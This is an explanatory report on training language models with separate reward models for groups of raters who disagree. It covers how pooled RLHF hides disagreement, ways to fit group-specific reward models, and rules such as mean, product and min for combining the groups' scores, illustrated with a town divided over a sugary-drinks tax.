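# Training language models against group-specific reward models so that answers satisfy opposing groups

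## One reward model for everyone, and why it hides disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's choices between answers. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually pool the choices of all their raters and fit one reward model to them.

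Pooling all raters' preferences into one reward model does little harm where raters want roughly the same thing. But on a question like taxation they may want opposite things, and a single score then has to favour one side or neither. Some researchers have proposed instead fitting a separate reward model to each group of raters and combining the scores by a rule that requires every group's approval. The groups can be demographic, ideological or clusters in the data.

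### From choices to a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three kinds of training that developers now combine after a model has learned to predict text: imitation of example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. RLHF is the main method for preference training, which Lambert says is largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. Answers to contested political questions also belong in the preference stage, because no program can check them.

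The process begins with a model that already follows instructions. Researchers call a language model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and this starting version is the *reference policy*. It generates two answers to a prompt, A and B, and a rater chooses. To turn many such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

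Here r is an answer's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater picks A. That chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its training minimises the following loss over all the recorded choices:

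loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

If the reward model gave the chosen answer an 88% chance, the loss is about 0.13. If it gave that answer only 12%, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is larger.

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving. Lambert explains that without some restraint like this, a policy optimized for high scores can end up producing repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense, because the reward model only imperfectly approximates people's judgments.

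This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r/β). Training therefore multiplies the original odds of any answer A over another answer B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

### What pooling does to a disagreement

The data in this process normally record which answer won and leave out who chose it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worked out what follows when the raters come from groups with different tastes. Say that group u supplies a share η(u) of the choices and picks A over B with probability p(u). The pooled data then show A winning with probability

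p = Σ η(u) × p(u)

which is the groups' choice probabilities averaged by group size. For one pair, the average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), where q is the reward model's probability that A wins, and this is smallest at q = p. So a reward model with enough data and flexibility reproduces the average, and its score difference is the log-odds of that average, log(p / (1 − p)).

If two groups are of equal size, and one always prefers A while the other always prefers B, then p = 0.5 and the fitted difference is log 1 = 0. The reward model would fit the same difference if everyone were indifferent and chose at random, so its output doesn't show whether people disagree or don't care. In both cases, training leaves the odds between A and B as they were in the reference policy.

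If the first group supplies 80% of the choices, the average is 0.8 and the reward difference is log 4, or about 1.39, in the majority's favour. The effect on the policy depends on β. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A by four, so a policy that started with even odds gives the minority's answer a fifth of the time. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 4^10, which is over a million, and the minority's answer almost disappears. Real training may not reach this exact optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

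There is some evidence of narrowing in actual models. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared the distribution of models' answers to survey questions with that of real respondents, before and after alignment training. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical distributions, and it also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. This result is consistent with the arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that pooled rewards are the cause, because these older models' training included more than RLHF.

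Fitting one reward model to everyone averages the groups' choice probabilities, so the result differs from fitting one model per group and averaging their scores. Suppose each group in the 80/20 case picks its favourite only 90% of the time. Separate reward models would give score differences of +2.20 and −2.20, with a size-weighted mean of 1.32. The pooled choices split 74 to 26, and a single reward model fitted to them gives a difference of 1.05.

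Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to another one. Suppose two equal groups each rank their own side's answer first, a compromise second and the opponents' answer last. Raters then split evenly on every pair, so all three answers receive the same score, even though the compromise is the only one that nobody ranks last. With an 80/20 split, the majority's answer comes first, the compromise second and the minority's answer third.

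Pairwise choices also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority depends on the information. In an example with invented numbers, mentioning the grant takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 users and gives twenty units to each of 20 users. The average gain is 3.2 units per user, but 80 of the 100 users prefer the answer without the mention, so the reward model learns to score the mention lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case. They also point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring intensity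 is sometimes safer.

### How poorly one model fits a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect by changing the mix of raters behind a single reward model. They instructed GPT-4 to act as two groups of raters, one preferring answers that an elementary school pupil could easily follow and the other preferring answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The table gives the share of choices that the reward model predicted correctly. The last column is an average calculated from the two before it, weighted by group size.

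| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.689 |

Accuracy on the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than chance. Most of the drop has already happened at two to one, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to lose its influence. I think the last column is the worrying one, because a developer who tested the reward model on raters in the same ten-to-one mix would see an accuracy of 0.689, nearly the same as for equal groups, and would have no reason to look further.

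The set-up is extreme because the two instructions contradict each other almost by design. They also concern style rather than politics. The preferences of human groups overlap more, so the fall would probably be smaller with them.

A smaller experiment suggests that a group's size only partly explains how well a single reward model serves it. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. Of these, 20 liked concise answers, 20 liked detailed ones and 20 liked technical ones. A single reward model agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the other two 41.2% and 40.3%. The paper calls the best-served group a majority, but all three had the same number of raters, so head count does not obviously explain the gap. The experiment used only 971 comparisons in total, so the exact figures deserve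 little weight.

A related problem appears in human data when raters follow different instructions. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on pairs of answers to trick prompts, one safe and one harmful. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, the helpfulness model in 52.4%, and the combined model in 25.1%, so the combined model's scores followed neither standard reliably.

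Pooling is still the right approach when raters differ only through random error, because averaging cancels the errors out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model then ranks answers by average benefit, provided the randomness is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Group-specific reward models are worth the trouble only where the disagreement is systematic. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions, and it is hard to settle with ordinary data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, hypothesizes that reward models become overconfident on disputed cases, as classifiers trained on majority labels do, but with three annotators per post it could not separate real differences in standards from error.

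### Three ways to avoid rejection

If the disagreement is systematic, a developer might reward only answers that both sides accept. For example, a town may be divided over a tax on sugary drinks, and a resident may ask a chatbot whether the council should adopt it. A plain yes or no will alienate one side, but at least three other kinds of answer might be acceptable to both.

A *common-ground answer* makes definite claims that both sides accept. An example is "If the council adopts the tax, it should publish drink sales every year and repeal the tax if sales have not fallen after three years." Supporters and opponents could both agree to this, and it is definite because it rules out keeping an ineffective tax.

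A *two-sided answer* describes each position in terms its holders would recognise. For example, a model might write that supporters of the tax want to reduce illness and think price is the most dependable way to change habits, while opponents think that adults should choose their own drinks and that the tax would burden poorer households most. Readers on either side can accept this answer as fair without agreeing with the other side.

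A *vague answer* avoids objection by committing to little. An example is "The issue is complex, and any policy should balance public health with fairness." No one in the town would reject this, but they wouldn't learn anything from it, including what their neighbours think.

A reward model only gives each of these texts a score, and all three could get an acceptable score from both groups. The rest of this report is about which one a combined reward selects.

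Sorensen and colleagues adapt the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time, to mean the set of all reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A model shows *Overton pluralism* when it presents that whole set, possibly combined in one response. They distinguish this from steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective on request, and from distributional pluralism, in which it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

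Of the three answers about the drinks tax, only the two-sided one comes close to Overton pluralism. The common-ground answer better fits their definition of a correct answer, which includes any answer that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with. But the vague answer fits that definition too, so agreement alone cannot distinguish a substantive shared claim from an empty one.

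Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that presenting every side risks false balance. If the window is too wide, an answer presents a poorly supported view as equal to a well supported one. They suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models at the time did this badly.

Ordinary RLHF may already produce some two-sided answers. Sorensen and colleagues expect it to do so to the extent that users like such answers, though raters' preference for assertive answers works against this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that longer conversational answers already typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model directly to present several perspectives. A method built on group approval therefore has to do better than both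 a single reward model that already yields some balance and a reward for balance itself.

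## Fitting a reward model to each group

A rule that requires every group's approval needs a score from each group. Researchers have obtained these scores by fitting a reward model to each labelled group of raters, using an algorithm to sort the raters into groups, including a person's written opinion in the input to a single reward model, or predicting how a group would answer a survey.

### Groups labelled in advance

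The simplest method requires a record of who made each choice. Developers ask raters for their party, age or country, split the raters' comparisons of answers by that label, and fit one Bradley-Terry reward model to each part. Each model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score that estimates how strongly one group, such as conservatives, would favor the answer.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

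They then fine-tuned seven language models separately on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. So a group's preferences carry over into the model, though these differences are small.

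A trait used to group raters may affect their ratings of one quality but not another. Political orientation had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, and gender had none on ratings of emotional awareness. A developer who split these raters by political orientation to train two toxicity reward models would probably get similar models, each trained on only part of the data.

People in the same group also disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals and 0.38 among both men and women. A reward model fitted to conservatives therefore still averages over people who disagree, which is the same problem, on a smaller scale, as fitting one model to everybody.

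Labels can't help if the answers being compared are too similar. Ali and colleagues cite the study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which found much less variation in preferences among 21 language models than among 15,000 people in five countries. If both answers in a comparison take the same position on the drinks tax, a rater who disagrees with it can't show that by choosing between them, so no group's reward model can learn about the disagreement.

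### Groups found in the choices

Developers often don't know which labels matter, or don't have any. Chakraborty and colleagues instead let the choices reveal the groups, using a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The data must show which comparisons came from the same rater, and the developer must fix the number of groups in advance. The algorithm starts with that many reward models and repeats two steps:

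1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability. This probability is the product of σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)) over all the rater's comparisons.
2. Refit each reward model, with the usual loss, to the choices of the raters assigned to it.

Suppose four residents of the town each make three comparisons between an answer that favours the drinks tax and one that opposes it. Model 1 initially happens to give the favourable answer a 70% chance of winning each comparison, while model 2 gives it 50%. The first step then goes as follows.

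| Rater | Choices in favour of the tax | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 of 3 | 0.343 | 0.125 | Model 1 |
| Ben | 2 of 3 | 0.147 | 0.125 | Model 1 |
| Chloe | 1 of 3 | 0.063 | 0.125 | Model 2 |
| Dev | 0 of 3 | 0.027 | 0.125 | Model 2 |

In the second step, the algorithm fits model 1 to the choices of Ana and Ben, who favoured the tax in five of six. The model's probability for the favourable answer rises to 83%, and its score difference grows from 0.85 to 1.61. Chloe and Dev favoured the tax in only one of their six choices, so model 2's score difference falls from 0 to −1.61. In the next round, Ben's choices have a probability of 0.116 under model 1 and 0.023 under model 2. Nobody changes group, so the algorithm stops. A single reward model fitted to all four people would have a score difference of 0.

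Ben joined model 1 by a narrow margin, but all of Ben's choices are assigned to it. The more common version of expectation-maximisation would have divided them between the two models, 54% to 46%. Here, Ben's one choice against the tax becomes noise in the supporters' model.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran the algorithm with two reward models on 60 training users, 30 from each of two groups. After the fourth iteration, it had assigned every user to the correct group. But GPT-4 had again simulated the users, their preferences were about style, and the algorithm was given the correct number of groups at the start. Real political opinions are unlikely to divide into such distinct groups.

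Gopinadh and colleagues used a different method and got a messier result. They summarised each of their 60 simulated raters by the content and length of the answers that rater preferred, then grouped similar raters with a standard clustering algorithm. The raters followed their group's taste only 80% to 85% of the time. The clusters matched the true groups with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

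Even so, fitting a reward model to each cluster raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy for the group that the single model had served best rose from 56.2% to 63.5%, although this group was now the worst served. So the sorting doesn't have to be perfect to help, at least in a small simulation that didn't include training a policy.

The algorithm doesn't label the groups it discovers, and they may not be the ideological groups a developer wants. It searches for the split that best explains people's choices, so it may group them by their taste for short answers, which could affect far more comparisons than their views on taxes. The result can also depend on the models' starting point. If models 1 and 2 had started out identical, the first step would have had no basis for separating the four residents.

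### One model that reads a person's opinion

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a system at DeepMind that writes consensus statements for small groups. The system needs to predict how much each member would agree with a draft. To do this, they trained one reward model for everyone, with the person's own words as part of the input, rather than sorting people into groups.

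The reward model is built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Its input is a short text with three labelled parts: a political question, one person's written opinion on it, and a candidate consensus statement. Its score predicts how strongly that person would agree with the statement, so the same statement can score high with one opinion and low with another.

To collect the training data, Bakker and colleagues asked people in the UK to write 10 to 200 words on a question and then rate each of six machine-written statements twice on a seven-point agreement scale. The researchers excluded about a third of the people because their two sets of ratings were too inconsistent. They turned each remaining person's six ratings into 15 pairs and dropped every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less. Someone who gave ratings of 7, 6, 6, 4, 3 and 2 would contribute ten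 pairs.

Two rounds of collection produced 10,434 pairs. Training used the same kind of loss as an ordinary reward model, with the opinion added to the prompt. It updated only the last 25 layers, and at the start it updated only the new final layer. The researchers stopped before one full pass through the pairs because the model had begun to overfit. Many pairs shared the same statements, so the model had already trained on most of them several times.

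The final reward model predicted people's choices better than six simple rules, such as picking the longest statement or the one that shared the most words with the opinion. The second round of data improved its accuracy by only about 1%.

With a model like this, a developer can form groups after training. To score an answer for opponents of the drinks tax, the developer could run the model once for each opponent's opinion and combine the scores. The developer can also include people who fit no label. But the method needs written opinions on each question, and a short text may leave out the objection that matters most.

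Bakker and colleagues also couldn't rule out that participants rated some statements higher for being better written. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn to reward good writing along with agreement.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) prompted existing reward models towards a target group's preferences and found that this did not overcome the models' biases. Bakker and colleagues' model, by contrast, had learned from thousands of examples how people's opinions relate to their ratings.

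### Predicting a group's survey answers

Surveys already record what many groups think, so some researchers use them instead of choices between answers. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small model to predict how a group would respond to a survey question. A language model first converts each question and option into a list of numbers. The small model then receives a few questions with the share of the group that chose each option, followed by a new question, and predicts the share for each new option, for example 60% in favour of a policy and 40% against.

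The training is federated, meaning that each group keeps its data and trains its own copy of the predictor. A central server then averages the copies:

shared parameters = Σ p(g) × parameters trained by group g

Here p(g) is group g's share of all the data. The server sends the result back, and the process repeats. Groups with more survey data have a larger p(g) and so have more influence on the shared predictor, but the example answers in the input still tailor its output to one group.

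Srewa and colleagues used the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, training on 60% of the groups and testing on the other 40%. The federated version scored about 4% higher than a centrally trained one on unseen groups, and its accuracy was nearly equal across those groups. It converged after 634 rounds, while central training took 1,180 passes through the data. Srewa and colleagues describe this as 46% faster, but each round included six local passes, so it did not necessarily take less computing.

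*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses each group's predictor as a reward model. The server sends the policy's answers to every group, and each group's predictor scores them locally and returns only the rewards. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) use the same arrangement in *APPA*. The task in their experiments is narrow. The policy outputs percentages for the survey options, or a ranking of them, and earns more reward the closer its output is to the group's predicted response. Because the reward is based on predicted answers rather than the group's real ones, the policy learns any errors the predictor makes about the group.

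For this report, the method's larger limitation is that a survey shows what share of a group supports the drinks tax, but not whether its members would accept a paragraph about it. An answer might avoid rejection by stating common ground, giving both sides or being vague. None of these three kinds of answer corresponds to a survey option, so a model that predicts survey answers can't tell them apart without further training on people's reactions to text.

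### How existing reward models serve different groups

Two audits from 2025 tested whether existing reward models, fitted without regard to groups, suit some groups better than others. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which more than 1,500 people around the world scored language models' answers. They used the scores to form pairs of answers and counted how often each of nine reward models preferred the same answer as the person. The table shows the gap in agreement between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points. The averages and the counts in the last column are calculated from the results for the nine models.

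| Attribute | Average gap | Range across models | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The gap between the highest and lowest figures tends to grow with the number of categories, and figures for small categories are noisy. These effects probably inflate the gap for religion, which has ten categories, and may explain why the large gaps for English proficiency were often not significant. The differences by location and ethnicity are smaller but more reliable. The audit covered nine attributes but not political affiliation, so it doesn't show how well these models serve the left and the right.

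In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would and then scored the answers. Answers in a non-religious voice averaged −6.33, compared with −6.94 for a Christian voice and −7.08 for a Muslim one. The differences could reflect a bias in the reward model, but GPT-4o may also have written weaker or more stereotyped answers for some groups.

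Their proposed repair trains a reward model to give equal scores to answers written for different groups, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original form. For one model based on LLaMA, the repair cut the average gap between groups from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but the model's score on a reasoning test fell from 94.5 to 86.1. The repair is also poorly suited to training for group approval, because a reward model that gives every group's answer the same score can't show which group would accept which answer.

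Elle compared seven open reward models with US survey answers from 60 groups. She converted each model's scores for the answer options into probabilities and measured how close these were to each group's responses. Overall fit depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups by fit was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher among income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and lower among ethnic groups (0.3).

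The absolute figures need some caution because the conversion depends on how widely a model spreads its scores, so a model with small score differences will seem moderate. The similar rankings are more informative, and they suggest that a developer can't expect to serve a poorly served group better just by switching to another off-the-shelf reward model.

### How the rating form changes what a model learns

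All of these methods require someone to decide beforehand how raters record their judgments and how to handle disagreements. Ali and colleagues tested both decisions on their toxicity ratings. About three raters judged each answer, and they disagreed at least slightly in roughly 85% of cases.

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the model before fine-tuning. Collapsing the same ratings to three points gave a reduction of 0.225, and collapsing them to a yes or no gave 0.198. The treatment of disagreement mattered more:

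| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Some of these results may reflect the amount of data, since requiring full agreement removes most of the answers. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain why majority voting did worse.

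The experiment measured toxicity, not whose values the model adopted, but majority voting could also shift influence between groups. Suppose a fifth of raters belong to a minority that always disagrees with the rest. They supply 20% of the individual ratings but form a majority on only about 10% of randomly drawn three-person panels. A developer who stores only the majority's verdict therefore roughly halves the minority's influence before fitting any reward model, and can't recover the lost ratings by splitting the data by group afterwards.

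### Who decides what counts as a group

Suppose that in the town divided over the drinks tax, everyone under 40 supports it, everyone older opposes it, and each party draws half its members from each age group. If a developer fits a reward model to each party, both models will score answers for and against the tax equally, because each party is evenly split. If the developer fits one to each age group instead, the two models will score those answers in opposite ways. The residents and their choices are the same in both cases, but only the age-based models would conflict under a rule that requires every group's approval.

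Splitting by every label at once would avoid this, but each added label leaves less data per group. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 raters, each of whom judged five answers. Dividing them evenly by three two-way labels, such as gender, politics and country, would leave about 137 people and 685 toxicity ratings for each of eight reward models. With so few ratings, a reward model could easily fit a few people's quirks instead of the group's view.

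In the other methods, the groups depend on different decisions. With expectation-maximisation, the developer chooses the maximum number of groups, and a faction too small to get its own reward model is included in another group's. With a model that reads opinions, the developer chooses whose opinions to collect. Survey predictors use the pollster's categories. In each case, dissenters within a group affect only that group's average, while a group with its own reward model may be able to block an answer.

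## Combining the groups' scores into one number

Each group's reward model scores an answer separately, but training needs a single number. The formula that combines the scores, called the *aggregation rule*, determines whose preferences prevail when the groups disagree. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two equal groups score three answers. One group gives them 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. All three answers average 0.5, so averaging the groups' scores can't pick out the second answer as the compromise, and neither could a pooled reward model. Picking it out requires a rule that penalises unequal scores.

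### Three rules and four answers

If u₁ to uₙ are the scores that n groups give an answer, the most common rules are:

- the *mean rule*: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- the *product rule*: u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- the *min rule*: the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

The mean rule counts a gain equally whichever group receives it, while the min rule counts only gains to the least satisfied group. The product rule falls between them because it depends on proportional changes. Raising a group's score from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the product by only an eighth. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have a mean of 2, but multiplying the two halves' scores gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the product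 rule ranks the first higher.

In the town divided over the drinks tax, group L supports the tax and group R opposes it. The table gives invented scores for four possible answers. Each score is the share of the group that would accept the answer, and bold marks each rule's choice.

| Answer | L | R | Mean | Product | Min | Mean weighted 80/20 towards L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.10 | **0.78** |
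| B: argues against it | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| C: vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | **0.50** | 0.50 |
| D: two-sided | 0.70 | 0.45 | **0.575** | **0.315** | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The mean and product rules select the two-sided answer, D. The min rule selects the vague one, C, because moving from C to D lowers group R's score by 0.05, and under this rule group L's gain of 0.20 can't make up for that. If D had scored 0.51 with group R, it would have won under the min rule too. So the min rule will select a vague answer when the alternative means even a small loss to the least satisfied group, but it doesn't reward vagueness in itself.

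Weighting the mean by group size makes the majority's partisan answer score highest again, much as pooling everyone's choices does. With the same 80/20 weights as exponents, the product rule still gives the two-sided answer, D, the highest score, at 0.64 compared with 0.61 for A.

### Rules between the mean and the minimum

A developer doesn't have to choose one of these three rules. Bakker and colleagues use a family of formulas from welfare economics, the isoelastic functions, which contains all of them:

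W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the mean. As α approaches 1 it becomes the nth root of the product, which ranks answers exactly as the product does, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum. Zhong and colleagues use the same family but make the exponent the parameter, which is 1 for the mean, 0 for the product and minus infinity for the minimum.

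In the drinks-tax example, C scores 0.5 at every α because both groups give it the same score. D scores 0.575 at α = 0, 0.561 at α = 1 and 0.548 at α = 2, and falls below 0.5 only when α exceeds about 6.9. C, the vague answer, therefore scores higher than D only under a rule close to the strict minimum.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a different family, known as log-sum-exp:

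(1/k) × log((exp(k × u₁) + … + exp(k × uₙ)) / n)

They also call the parameter α, but it works differently, so this report calls it k. Negative values of k move the combined score towards the lowest group score, positive values move it towards the highest, and k = 0 gives the mean. In the drinks-tax example, D beats C by 0.511 to 0.5 at k = −10, but C wins once k falls below about −13. At k = 1, the partisan answers A and B each score 0.613 and beat D's 0.583, because a positive k gives more weight to the higher group score.

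A developer who wants every group's approval therefore needs a negative k. Park and colleagues justify their family with six axioms. One is the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving benefit from a better-served group to a worse-served one should not make the outcome worse. Applied strictly, the principle rules out positive values of k.

Isoelastic functions need positive scores, and their ranking of answers stays the same if every group's scores double. Log-sum-exp accepts negative scores, which ordinary reward models often produce, and its ranking stays the same if every group's scores rise by the same amount. With either family, the ranking can change if only one group's scores double or rise.

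In practice, the choice of rule may matter less than the example suggests. Bakker and colleagues' system writes 16 draft statements and picks the one with the highest combined score, so they could change the rule without retraining anything. They asked people to rate the statements that the mean, product and min rules picked. No rule's picks did reliably better than the others on the measure that rule was meant to maximize. The only difference larger than chance was that the mean rule's picks tended to have higher minimum agreement than the min rule's picks, even though the min rule selects for minimum agreement. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the mean rule was already raising the lowest scores, so the other rules could improve little on it.

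### Why one group's scores may not be comparable with another's

The drinks-tax table assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same thing in both groups. Training reward models on choices between answers doesn't guarantee this. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add any constant to all of group R's scores for a prompt without changing how well the reward model predicts R's choices. Developers therefore can't tell from comparisons which constant is right.

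With a single reward model this is harmless, because the trained policy also depends only on differences between scores. But the min rule compares one group's score with another's. Adding 0.1 to all of R's scores changes C to (0.50, 0.60) and D to (0.70, 0.55). The minimum is now 0.50 for C and 0.55 for D, so the rule switches from C, the vague answer, to D, the two-sided one, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

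Changing the unit of one person's rewards causes a different problem. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that person, but it can change which policy has the highest total reward across everyone. The next table shows which answer each rule picks after each kind of change.

| Change to the scores | Mean rule | Product rule | Min rule |
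|---|---|---|---|
| None | D | D | C |
| Add 0.1 to all of R's scores | D | D | **D** |
| Double all of L's scores | **A** | D | C |

Adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change which answer the mean rule picks, because it raises every answer's mean equally. Changing the unit of one group's scores doesn't change which answer the product rule picks, because doubling those scores, for example, doubles every product. Adding a constant can change the product rule's pick, although this one doesn't. The product rule also fails with negative scores, since an answer that both groups score at −2 has a product of 4. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant large enough to make all scores positive. They note that this constant has no effect on the predicted choices but may change which policy comes out best.

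With log-sum-exp, adding a constant c to one group's scores implicitly changes that group's weight, because it multiplies the group's term in the sum by exp(k × c). At k = −10, adding 0.1 to R's scores multiplies R's term by 0.37, so R's dissatisfaction counts just over a third as much as before.

Bradley-Terry gives scores a unit of sorts, since a one-point lead always means a 73% chance of being chosen. But that unit measures how consistently a group chooses, not how much its members care. If 90% of L's raters pick one answer over another, L's scores for the two differ by 2.20. If R's raters split 60 to 40, R's scores differ by only 0.41, even if everyone in R feels strongly. A group with more internal disagreement therefore has smaller score differences and less influence on the mean.

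Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per rater isn't enough to determine which answer a more egalitarian rule should select, because indifferent raters and evenly split raters can produce the same data. Labelling the groups helps with disagreement between groups but not within them. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of people. The time a rater takes to choose can also carry some information about how strong their preference is.

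### What each rule needs to compare

The choice of rule therefore depends partly on which comparisons between groups make sense. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) brings together classic results on this question for engineers who allocate water or road space. It starts from two main axioms: if every group prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank it higher, and the ranking of two outcomes must depend only on the groups' scores for those two. The table restates the paper's results for scores instead of costs.

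| What is comparable across groups | Rule that the axioms allow |
|---|---|
| Levels only: which group is worse off | Min rule (with a further mild fairness condition) |
| Gains only: which group gains more | Weighted sum |
| Levels and gains | Mean plus an adjustment for inequality, such as a blend of mean and minimum |
| Neither | None, unless the rule may refer to a fixed benchmark outcome; then, a product of gains over that benchmark |

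*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) also arrives at a weighted product of gains over a baseline when payoffs aren't comparable between people.

Bradley-Terry scores fit the "gains only" row at best, because an arbitrary constant can be added to each group's scores. Someone who accepts consistency of choice as a common unit across groups can justify a weighted sum. Without a common unit, one can still use a product of gains over a benchmark. Training on the least satisfied group's score (the min rule) requires comparing score levels across groups. Choices between answers don't provide comparable levels, so the data don't show which group is least satisfied.

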